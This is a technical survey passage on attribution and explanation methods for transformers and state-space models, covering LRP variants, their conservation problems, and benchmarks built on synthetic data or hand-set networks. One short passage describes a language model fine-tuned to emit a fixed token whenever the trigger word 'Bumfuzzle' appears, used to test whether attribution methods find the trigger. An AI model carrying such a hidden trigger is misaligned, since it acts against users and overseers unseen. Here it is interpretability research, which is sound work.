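
### Treating weights and scales as constants

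*XAI for Transformers* repairs both layers with one idea. During the backward pass, it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as fixed numbers. Each layer is then linear, and the basic LRP rule applies. For attention this gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

The LayerNorm rule has the same form and produces the last column of the table above. The two-patch example from the discussion of Grad-CAM has features 1 and 3, attention weights 0.9 and 0.1, and an output of 1.2. The attention rule gives the two patches scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The implementation takes a few lines of code to exclude the two quantities from the gradient computation, then runs ordinary gradient×input.

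The main comparison starts from an empty input and adds words or graph nodes in order of score, highest first. The measure is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 (reviews) | IMDB (reviews) | BACE (molecules) | MNIST (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
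| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets in the paper, but nearly all of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule alone made the result slightly worse on IMDB. The attention rule helped more in a second test, which removes the lowest-scoring words first and measures the squared change in the output. On SST-2, gradient×input scored 2.10 in this test, the LayerNorm rule 1.78, and both rules together 1.56 (lower is better).

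The digit results show that a method can lose conservation and still rank inputs well. On the digit network, the sum of the gradient×input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output, a severe failure of conservation, yet gradient×input scored 0.942 against 0.948 for the repaired method. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they provide little evidence about whether the sizes are right.

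Holding the attention weights constant prevents relevance from flowing through the queries and keys. Suppose a user asks for the second of two numbers. The word "second" may determine which number the network attends to without adding anything to the value it copies, and the rule would miss that influence. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that the early implementation also lacked a rule for the activation functions in the fully connected blocks between attention layers.

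### Sending relevance through the softmax

Later papers call the constant-weight method CP-LRP. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, reopen the path through the queries and keys with two new rules. One is the equal split from the $a \cdot b$ example, in which a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of its relevance. For the attention output $O = AV$, the weight $A_{ji}$ receives

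$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

and the values receive the other half, by the same formula summed over $j$. The second rule takes the relevance of the softmax outputs $s_i$ back to the match scores $z_i$:

$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_k R(s_k) \Big)$$

In the two-patch example, match scores of 2.2 and 0 produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The product rule splits the output of 1.2 equally between the values and the weights, so the values get 0.45 and 0.15, and so do the weights. The softmax rule then gives the first match score 2.2·(0.45 − 0.9·0.6), or about −0.2, and the second one zero. The negative sign makes sense because the strong match with the first patch lowered the output to 1.2, from the 2 that equal attention would have given. CP-LRP can't show this effect because it treats the attention weights as constants and so gives the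 match scores no relevance.

However, the scores now sum to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 1.2. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden bias. A softmax over $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ even when all of them are zero, so in their view part of its output belongs to no input. *XAI for Transformers* rejects such a bias and requires all relevance to reach the inputs. Perturbation tests cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what an explanation should add up to.

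The first three columns below show the area Achtibat and colleagues measured between two curves, one for removing the least relevant parts first and one for removing the most relevant first. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring token was inside the answer to a question about a text passage.

| Method | ViT-B/16, photographs | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, answer located |
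|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

On the vision transformer, the new attention rules add little. The increase from 2.53 to 6.06 comes from using the gamma rule in the linear layers, which suppresses noise, and AttnLRP adds only 0.13 more. The tuned comparison in *Playing the network backward*, where LRP-γ and AttnLRP tied on ViT-B/16, is consistent with this. Reports that "AttnLRP works on ViTs" therefore mostly reflect the gamma setting, which Achtibat and colleagues say still needs careful adjustment on these networks.

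The language models are better evidence for the new rules, because neither method used the gamma rule on them. The largest gain is on Mixtral, which uses a softmax to route tokens to "expert" subnetworks and also multiplies activations in its fully connected layers. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, AttnLRP located the answer in 94% of cases and CP-LRP in 91%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from softmaxes and products outside ordinary attention. The answer test also assumes that the network used only the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede isn't quite true.

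### One function, two explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that attributions should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function must get the same explanation. They showed that rearranging ReLU operations could make LRP violate this. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule violates it too.

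The proof needs only the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. If the program computes $x_1 x_2$ first, the output of 24 is split into 12 for $x_3$ and 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_2 x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| Procedure | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
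| Equal split, all three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

All three versions of the equal split conserve the total, so a conservation check can't tell them apart.

This matters in practice for linear attention, which is efficient because it changes the order of multiplication. If the program multiplies queries and keys first, the values get half the relevance and the queries and keys get a quarter each. If it multiplies keys and values first, the queries get half instead. A programmer who changes the order to save computing time therefore changes the heatmap without changing any prediction.

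To measure the size of the effect, You and colleagues trained a small network with linear attention on 14×14-pixel handwritten digits, and it reached 85% accuracy. They built two versions with the same weights but different orders of multiplication. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, while the AttnLRP maps for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which fixes their order, so this experiment doesn't carry over to it directly. You et al. suggest only that standard attention may have similar problems. CP-LRP would avoid this particular ambiguity because, with queries and keys both treated as constants, the values receive all the relevance in either order. But this choice is a convention, since nothing in the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ marks one factor as the value and the other two as weights.

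### Agreement with leave-one-out

In the same paper, You and colleagues compare both LRP variants with leave-one-out, which is single-token occlusion. They fine-tuned BERT on movie reviews, masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the class score, and correlated these changes with each method's attributions. The table also gives the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first; a larger gap is better.

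| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short SST sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. The rule extrapolates from the slope at the current match scores, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token. When they switched off the softmax path one layer at a time, agreement improved most for the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12.

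The advantage nearly disappears on the longer IMDB reviews, and the removal gap on SST slightly favours AttnLRP. Leave-one-out is also an unreliable standard for comparison, since its own removal gap on IMDB is 3.14, less than half that of either LRP variant. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so leave-one-out underrates each word.

In the two-patch example, leave-one-out and CP-LRP give the first patch scores of opposite sign. Masking that patch leaves all the attention on the second and raises the output from 1.2 to 3, so its leave-one-out score is −1.8. CP-LRP gives it +0.9. Both scores are valid, but leave-one-out includes the effect of attention moving to the second patch, while CP-LRP measures what the first patch contributed at the original attention weights.

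The averages are harder to interpret because You and colleagues rescaled every map to sum to one. If they did this by dividing each map by its total, a negative total would flip every sign in the map, and so flip the sign of its correlation. This might help explain why integrated gradients and leave-one-out had a correlation of −0.37 on the digit network, which is strange for two methods that both measure how pixels affect the output. The correlation of 0.79 between the two orders of multiplication is more reliable evidence, since the maps come from the same method and the same function.

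### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so transformers supply position separately. The original ViT adds a learned position vector $P_i$ to the content vector $E_i$ of each patch. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods trace relevance back to the content and lose the share that belongs to position. They recover it with the usual rule for sums:

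$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i)$$

If a feature's content part is 3 and its position part is 1, a quarter of its relevance goes to position. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the positional share was 16.75% in the tiny version, 22.39% in the small and 9.22% in the base. Many language models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In those models, the method collects positional relevance separately in every layer.

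Whether relevance is lost depends on where the calculation stops. *XAI for Transformers* checked conservation on vectors that already include position, so no relevance was lost at that step, but a map that continues down to pixels or word meanings does lose relevance.

Bakish and colleagues also construct a tiny transformer whose attention depends only on position and whose values are the same constant for every token. Changing the tokens never changes this network's output, so zero is the right score for their content. Earlier rules give both tokens that score, which they call unfaithful. The map's actual flaw is that it has no place to record the contribution of position.

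The reported gains are moderate. On IMDB with LLaMA 2-7B, the area under the curve for adding words rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796. On DeiT, removing the least relevant pixels first hurt performance less than it did with AttnLRP, by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. Removing the most relevant pixels first should hurt performance quickly, but the method did worse than AttnLRP on this test in three of six comparisons. Overlap with object outlines rose from 50.1% to 51.4% on the base model and from 52.9% to 55.9% on the tiny one, but this improvement matters only if the network used the object.

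It's also unclear whether restored conservation produced these gains. The final map adds up only positive relevance, so it doesn't sum to the output. When Bakish and colleagues dropped their scheme for collecting positive relevance separately in each layer, the LLaMA score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Maps made from positional relevance alone scored 0.771, nearly as high as AttnLRP's, which they take as a sign of how much position matters. In a ViT, some of that similarity is built in, because a patch's positional relevance is a share of whatever relevance reached that patch.

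### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running memory. At each step $t$ the network updates a state $h_t$ and reads its output from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, which lets it keep some information and discard the rest. It has no softmax between tokens for AttnLRP's rule to handle, but it again multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces the loss of conservation to three places.

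One is the recurrence above, where the fix is to hold $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant. Another is a gate that multiplies the result by a second signal. This doubles the relevance, as in the $a \cdot b$ example, and the fix is to halve it. The last is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = -2$ it outputs −0.24, but gradient×input gives +0.18, so even the sign is wrong. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant corrects this.

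They tested the result on Vim-S, a Mamba network for images, with the same kind of removal gap as in the AttnLRP comparison.

| Method on Vim-S, ImageNet | Removal gap |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 |
| LRP with a normalisation rule only | 2.548 |
| Best attention-style method | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |
| MambaLRP without the SiLU repair | 4.618 |
| MambaLRP without the gate repair | 4.022 |
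| MambaLRP without the recurrence repair | 0.144 |

Gradient×input did no better than chance. The recurrence repair is by far the most important. LRP with only the other two repairs scored much lower than LRP with none, though the two versions also treat convolutions differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. An incomplete set of repairs can evidently be worse than a crude method, which is a good reason not to run LRP on a new architecture with whatever rules happen to match.

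Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to known reasoning. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three text lengths, and asked a Mamba language model with 2.8 billion parameters to retrieve it. When the model answered correctly, it must have read the passkey, since the filler doesn't contain it, and MambaLRP's highest-scoring tokens matched the passkey's location. This is more convincing than the removal gap, but it covers a simple case with one relevant passage. MambaLRP also shares a limitation with CP-LRP. Because it treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, it gives no credit to a token that matters only because it makes the network keep or forget something else.

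### Rules for newer attention designs

Nishankar and colleagues reported AttnLRP results only for ViT-B/16 because the AttnLRP software has no rules for windowed, linear and other newer kinds of attention. That was the right decision, since heatmaps produced with a generic fallback would not have been AttnLRP heatmaps.

In *HiLRP*, a follow-up led by the same first author, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended AttnLRP naively to five newer backbones, using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. Deep in the networks, the total relevance either collapsed to exactly zero or grew to several times the output, yet the heatmaps still located objects well. This is the same failure as in the LayerNorm example, but in full-scale networks, and one overlooked layer is enough to cause it. A widely used model library defines its own variants of the normalisation layers, which can bypass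 a rule attached to the standard layer without any error message. HiLRP therefore stops the program if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

HiLRP reduces the attention designs to four kinds of operation:

- Linear maps, including patch merging and other steps that shrink the grid, use the gamma rule.
- Products of two activations treat one factor as constant, as CP-LRP does.
- Normalisation and gates treat the divisor or the gate as constant.
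- Reindexing, such as cutting the grid into windows or shifting it, passes relevance along unchanged.

If each operation conserves relevance, so does any chain of them, apart from what biases and stabilising constants absorb. A new architecture then needs only a list that assigns each of its modules to one of the four kinds. *Always Keep Your Promises* instead works directly on the graph of operations that the software records when the network runs. The method moves backward from the output, and an operation normally passes relevance on only after receiving it from everything that used its result. This removes most of the manual work. However, if such a method splits products equally, the recorded order of operations determines the explanation, which makes this kind of method the most exposed to the objection by You and colleagues.

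HiLRP's four rules do not cover every architecture. MobileViT-v2 uses a type of normalisation and gating outside these rules, and HiLRP located objects worst on that network. State-space models would need a fifth rule for the recurrence. EfficientViT needed its own, lower gamma setting in the convolutional layers (0.05 instead of 0.25).

On EfficientViT, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 97% of images, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues say this proves little, because a fixed blob in the centre of the image scores almost as well. They therefore rely more on conservation and on agreement with Shapley values, which they estimated on 50 images.

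The rule that conserves relevance best may not be the one that locates objects best. In the HiLRP ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights constant kept 0.82. Yet on ViT-B the softmax rule located objects better. HiLRP holds the weights constant by default despite the lower localisation score, which is reasonable for anyone who wants scores that add up to the prediction.

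## How can a test know what a network used?

Most evidence for the repaired LRP methods still comes from finding objects, deleting inputs and adding up scores, none of which establishes what the network used. Researchers can establish this without a heatmap in three ways. They can design the data so that only one part of each input predicts the label. They can then check the trained network by changing one feature at a time. Or they can skip training and set the weights themselves, which gives the most certainty but produces the networks least like those in use.

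### Designing the data

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of simple shapes for studying variants of Grad-CAM. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's size, colour, angle and position are random. Every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background can't predict the label. Three CNNs and a Swin transformer reached about 99% accuracy on new images, and Domeniconi and colleagues "reasonably assume" that the networks relied on the shape.

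That is a fair assumption about the background, but it doesn't identify which part of the shape mattered, because a network can recognise a square by its corners. Suppose the shape covers 100 pixels and the network uses only 10 of them. The answer key marks all 100, and the score is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the key. A map spread evenly over the shape scores 1, while a faithful map of the 10 pixels scores $10/\sqrt{10 \cdot 100} \approx 0.32$.

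The problem is less serious for rejecting bad metrics, which was the dataset's main purpose. Average Drop multiplies the image by its heatmap and measures how far the class probability falls. Of the metrics tested, it had the lowest correlation with similarity to the key. This is unsurprising because a heatmap that equals 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses all the features its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. An explanation method that correctly gave the centre no importance would have scored lower when judged against the intended features.

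The same uncertainty affects comparisons between architectures. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a small CNN and a small ViT on images of shapes pasted onto textures that didn't predict the class. Integrated gradients put 95% of its attribution on the shape for the CNN but only 68% for the ViT. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the ViT lacks a CNN's built-in preference for local features. But integrated gradients may work less well on the ViT, and neither network had fully learned the task, with test accuracies of 86% and 82%.

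### Checking the trained network

Swapping the textures while keeping the shapes the same would help separate these explanations. If the output changed, the ViT was using the texture. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* checks its networks on controlled combinations of features before testing any heatmaps. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes individual parts of synthetic birds.

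*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) extends the bird test to silhouettes, time series and tables. Like occlusion, it defines a component's importance as the drop in output when that component is removed.

This definition is about the network, not the data. If a designer defines a species by its beak and wings but the network uses only the beak, the correct explanation is the beak. The network doesn't have to be accurate. The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63 (the score combines precision and recall), but removing a component still had a definite effect on its output. The original bird dataset includes training images with missing parts so that removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image.

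On the silhouettes, no method matched the answer key well, and the best method depended on the measure. The plain gradient overlapped more with the key than LIME did (0.38 against 0.29, where 1 is perfect). But LIME was far better at separating important locations from random ones (0.93 against 0.50, where 0.50 is chance level). The key gives every pixel of a part the same value, which helps a method that scores whole regions.

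Like the single-patch deletion test, this approach misses parts that can substitute for each other. If the beak and the wings are each enough for the prediction, both get an importance of zero unless the evaluator also removes them together. With six parts, 64 images cover every combination, but testing every combination of pixels is impractical.

A similar approach works for language models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one to answer with a fixed token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In the version trained most heavily to do this, removing words one at a time scored 1.00 for locating the trigger, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. They suggest that integrated gradients fails because its path from the baseline passes through inputs that correspond to no word. The test favours word removal, though, because the trigger is by design the word whose presence changes the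 answer.

### Setting the weights by hand

A designer who chooses every weight doesn't have to infer the network's rule from its behaviour. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, build a CNN out of logical operations. With $[\,\cdot\,]$ meaning that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, the building blocks are

$$a \text{ AND } b = [a + b - 1], \qquad a \text{ OR } b = [a + b], \qquad \text{NOT } a = [1 - a]$$

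AND gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 if only one is 1. Each operation needs at most two weights and a bias, so ordinary network layers can compute it.

The first convolutional layer detects 3×3-pixel patterns. Three more layers combine up to four patterns into a "concept", for example "(pattern 7 and pattern 10) or (pattern 4 and pattern 1)". Each image is a 3×3 grid with room for nine concepts, and three fully connected layers define the classes by which concepts appear in which positions. One class requires a concept at both positions 1 and 2, another requires it at exactly one of them, and a third requires it to be absent from positions 1 to 4.

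Brandt and colleagues derive the correct explanation by working backward from the class score. AND and NOT pass their full influence to each input, while OR divides it among the active inputs. At the bottom, the researchers multiply each pattern's influence by the detector's weights and the pixel values. For example, one row of a pattern has pixel values of ½, 1 and ½ and weights of 1, 0 and −1, so the contributions are ½, 0 and −½. The brightest pixel contributes nothing because its weight is zero, and the last pixel counts against a pattern that it belongs to, which an outline drawn around the object could not show.

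For concepts that count against the class, they use one minus the pixel value, so a dark pixel can receive credit for being dark.

They then compared 14 attribution methods with these contributions. The table shows six of the methods. "Correctness" combines precision and recall for positive and negative contributions. The insertion score is the proxy metric computed by restoring the highest-scoring pixels first.

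| Method | Relevance mass | Correctness | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gradient×input | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| RISE | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

RISE puts almost none of its attribution on the right pixels, but its insertion score is higher than that of integrated gradients. Its maps appeared to be offset for unknown reasons, so the software may be partly responsible for the low correctness. Guided Backprop has the best insertion score of all 14 methods but is only moderately correct.

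Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in insertion scores with a hand-built CNN that counts the pixels of each colour and picks the most common colour. They made one version respond unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar images. On that version, the ranking of explanation methods by insertion score had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking. Without the unpredictable behaviour, the correlation was still only 0.42. Deletion scores did better, with correlations of 0.47 on the unpredictable version and 0.61 on the other.

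Grad-CAM passed the colour-counting test for positive contributions but did badly on the logical network. In the colour-counting network, a pixel of the right colour counts equally wherever it is, so averaging the gradient over positions loses little information. In the logical network, whether a concept counts depends on its position. Testing a method on a single hand-built network therefore can't show whether it works on CNNs in general.

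### Four failures on hand-built networks

*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, extends the logical network. It provides hand-designed vision transformers as well as CNNs, each with exact contributions. It also reports four failures of common attribution methods, and the CNN from 2023 helps explain how each can arise.

Methods do not explain positive and negative contributions equally well. On the 2023 network, Guided Backprop had a precision of 0.70 for positive contributions and 0.44 for negative ones, and SmoothGrad had 0.70 and 0.47. Grad-CAM had a precision of 1.00 for negative contributions, but only because it never gives negative scores and so can't give wrong ones. This put its combined score for negative contributions (0.59) above that of Guided Backprop (0.52). Precision and recall are therefore more informative here separately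 than as an average.

Some heatmaps highlight every instance of a concept, even when only some instances affect the output. Suppose a concept appears in two cells of the 3×3 grid and the class depends only on the first. The gradient is 1 at the first cell and 0 at the other eight. Grad-CAM replaces all nine gradients with their average, 1/9, so it gives both instances a score of 1/9. Multiplying the feature map by the gradient at each position would score them 1 and 0 instead.

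Explanation methods also get non-linear relations wrong. The class defined by a concept appearing at exactly one of two positions follows the rule (A or B) and not (A and B). If A is present and B is absent, removing A would change the classification, and so would adding B. Brandt and colleagues argue that a correct explanation must show both. Only LIME, KernelSHAP and deconvolution did so even partly. Deconvolution highlighted B because B has a positive gradient in "A or B", which is unrelated to why B's absence matters.

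The last failure is that methods don't show when an input belongs to a class because something is absent. For example, $f = 1 - a$ outputs 1 at $a = 0$. Gradient×input gives $0 \cdot (-1) = 0$, and occlusion that replaces $a$ with zero changes nothing. Integrated gradients also gives 0 from a baseline of zero, but from a baseline of $a = 1$ it gives $(0 - 1)(-1) = 1$, which attributes the whole output to $a$. So a different baseline can fix the problem in this small function. In the full network, a detector that finds no pattern also has an inactive ReLU, which blocks the gradient.

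The most useful test of transfer would compare a hand-built CNN with a hand-built ViT that follows the same rule. If a method gave the right answer on the CNN and a wrong one on the ViT, different reasoning could not explain the failure. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) makes this kind of comparison with two recurrent networks. Both decide whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, and they classify every string identically. One keeps counts of letters and pairs, while the other stores only its current state and overwrites it at each step.

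Hao removed the highest-scoring letters until no such pair remained. On average, the best possible strategy has to remove 42.7% of the string, and a random one 96.1%. With integrated gradients (IG), the figure was 47.5% for the counting network and 94.9% for the other. IG went from nearly optimal to nearly random even though the two networks classify strings the same way. This doesn't contradict the theorem that IG gives the same scores for networks that compute the same function, because the two networks can still differ on the in-between inputs along IG's path.

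### A unit test for interactions

In software, a unit test checks one small behaviour of a program. *XAI-Units* applies this idea to attribution by pairing small datasets with hand-set networks, each built around one behaviour. One test covers a number $x$ whose weight depends on a category $c$, as the effect of salary on a credit score might depend on whether the client is young or old.

Let the weight be 2 if $c = 0$ and 5 if $c = 1$. For $x = 3$ and $c = 1$ the output is 15. The answer key first sets $x$ to zero and credits it with the drop, which is 15 − 0 = 15. It then sets $c$ to zero, which has no further effect, so $c$ gets 0. The result is different if we remove $c$ first:

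| Order of removal | Score of x | Score of c |
|---|---|---|
| x first (the answer key) | 15 | 0 |
| c first | 6 | 9 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley values) | 10.5 | 4.5 |

All three rows add up to 15. Shapley values lose points in this test only because the key uses one order instead of the average. In another test, where a categorical feature cancels a number, the key removes the categorical feature first. Neither order is wrong, but a method's score depends on which one the designer chose.

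On the hand-set network, integrated gradients (IG) matches the key of 15 and 0 exactly. A network that computed $(2 + 3c)\,x$ would give the same output for every valid input, but IG would return 10.5 and 4.5. The difference comes from values of $c$ between 0 and 1, which IG's path passes through but which never occur in the data. On networks trained for this task, IG's mean squared error rose from 0 to 0.084, close to the 0.074 of Shapley values. This would make sense if trained networks change gradually between the two categories.

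Another test in the package covers features that matter because they are zero. According to Lee and colleagues, a good method should give such a feature a non-zero score. But the key's formula measures the effect of setting a feature to zero, so it gives 0 to a feature that is already zero. IG's perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that IG can explain absence.

Unit tests can catch software errors. DeepLIFT should have had no error on a test with irrelevant inputs, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong case, and correcting it reduced the error to 0.

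### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, which would be tedious to set one by one. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on a single position become fully connected layers. The "select" and "aggregate" operations together become an attention head, which moves information between positions. "Select" specifies which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there.

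The main example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the results are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The compiler lists the program's steps and the values each step can produce, translates each step into a block of weights, and arranges the blocks into layers. In the resulting network, a fully connected layer marks each token as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages these marks over the positions up to the current one. Each variable has its own dimensions, so an observer can read all the intermediate results.

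Even knowing this much doesn't determine the attribution. The output at the last position is ½. If we replace one "x" with another letter, the output falls to ¼, so each "x" gets ¼ and the other letters get zero. If we delete tokens instead, removing an "x" lowers the output to ⅓, while removing the "a" raises it to ⅔. Each "x" then gets +1/6, and the "a" and the "c" get −1/6 each. The attributions differ, even though the program is the same, because replacement and deletion define a missing token differently.

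### Are hand-built networks too clean?

A method can pass a test on a hand-built network and still fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues therefore call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Their compiled transformers contain no LayerNorm, so a method that mishandles it could pass every test on them. When *XAI for Transformers* repaired gradient×input, most of the improvement came from changing how the method handles LayerNorm.

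Making the networks more realistic can remove the certainty about what they compute. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting program by training a projection that maps its variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, even though the training rewarded matching them. The network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate on–off signal for each position. So accuracy alone can't confirm that a trained network follows the program.

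Zhang and colleagues defend hand-built networks by limiting the conclusions they draw from them. If a method is supposed to work on a whole class of networks, a failure on one of them refutes that claim, but a pass doesn't show that the method works on the rest. Their CNN has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it isn't trivial.

This reply holds unless the failure is specific to the hand-set weights, as it sometimes is. In the *XAI-Units* test where one feature cancels another, IG's error was 0.175 on the hand-set network but 0.060 on trained ones. The hand-set network pushes the gradient to zero when the features cancel. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over several neurons, so some of the gradient survives. Hao's networks also rely on gates pushed to their extremes, where gradients vanish. A failure on a hand-built network is most convincing when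 its cause also exists in trained networks. Grad-CAM's averaging over positions does, because it is part of the method's formula.

### Correct relative to what?

The other serious objection is that writing an answer key requires choices that the network's weights don't determine, such as the baseline. In the colour-counting images, the background has an RGB value of (20, 20, 20), and the network is built to ignore it. Integrated gradients failed the test by Zhang and colleagues with the usual black baseline but passed with the true background colour as the baseline, which gives background pixels a score of zero. For a photograph, nobody knows the right baseline, and there may not be one.

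The other choice is how to share credit. A comparison with standard methods shows that Brandt and colleagues' rules for AND and OR follow different conventions. In each row, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero.

| Operation | Output | Answer key | Occlusion | IG and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| a OR b | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

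The key matches occlusion for AND, and IG and Shapley values for OR. Both rules are sensible, since both inputs of an AND are necessary and either input of an OR is enough. The evaluators rescale every map by its largest value, so doubling all the scores has no effect. But in a class that combines the two operations, no standard method can be expected to match the key exactly, so a small shortfall isn't evidence of a fault.

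Changing the definition of importance can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) uses a synthetic function whose true attribution can be derived for every sample. Gradient×input, IG and occlusion were among the methods that best matched the true attribution, while the plain gradient measured sensitivity instead of attribution. On the tables of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the plain gradient came first with a similarity of 0.98, and IG reached 0.64.

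The reason is that they don't remove a feature from the table. They lower it by one of 100 steps, which avoids choosing a baseline and keeps every altered input valid. But for such a small step, the importance of feature $x_j$ is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

so the answer key is nearly the gradient itself. The labels in this experiment depend on whether the sum $0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.1$, the first term supplies 0.5 and the third only 0.02. Yet lowering $x_1$ by one step changes the sum by about 0.00006, while lowering $x_3$ changes it by 0.0019. For a network that follows this sum, the key would rate $x_3$ about thirty times as important as $x_1$.

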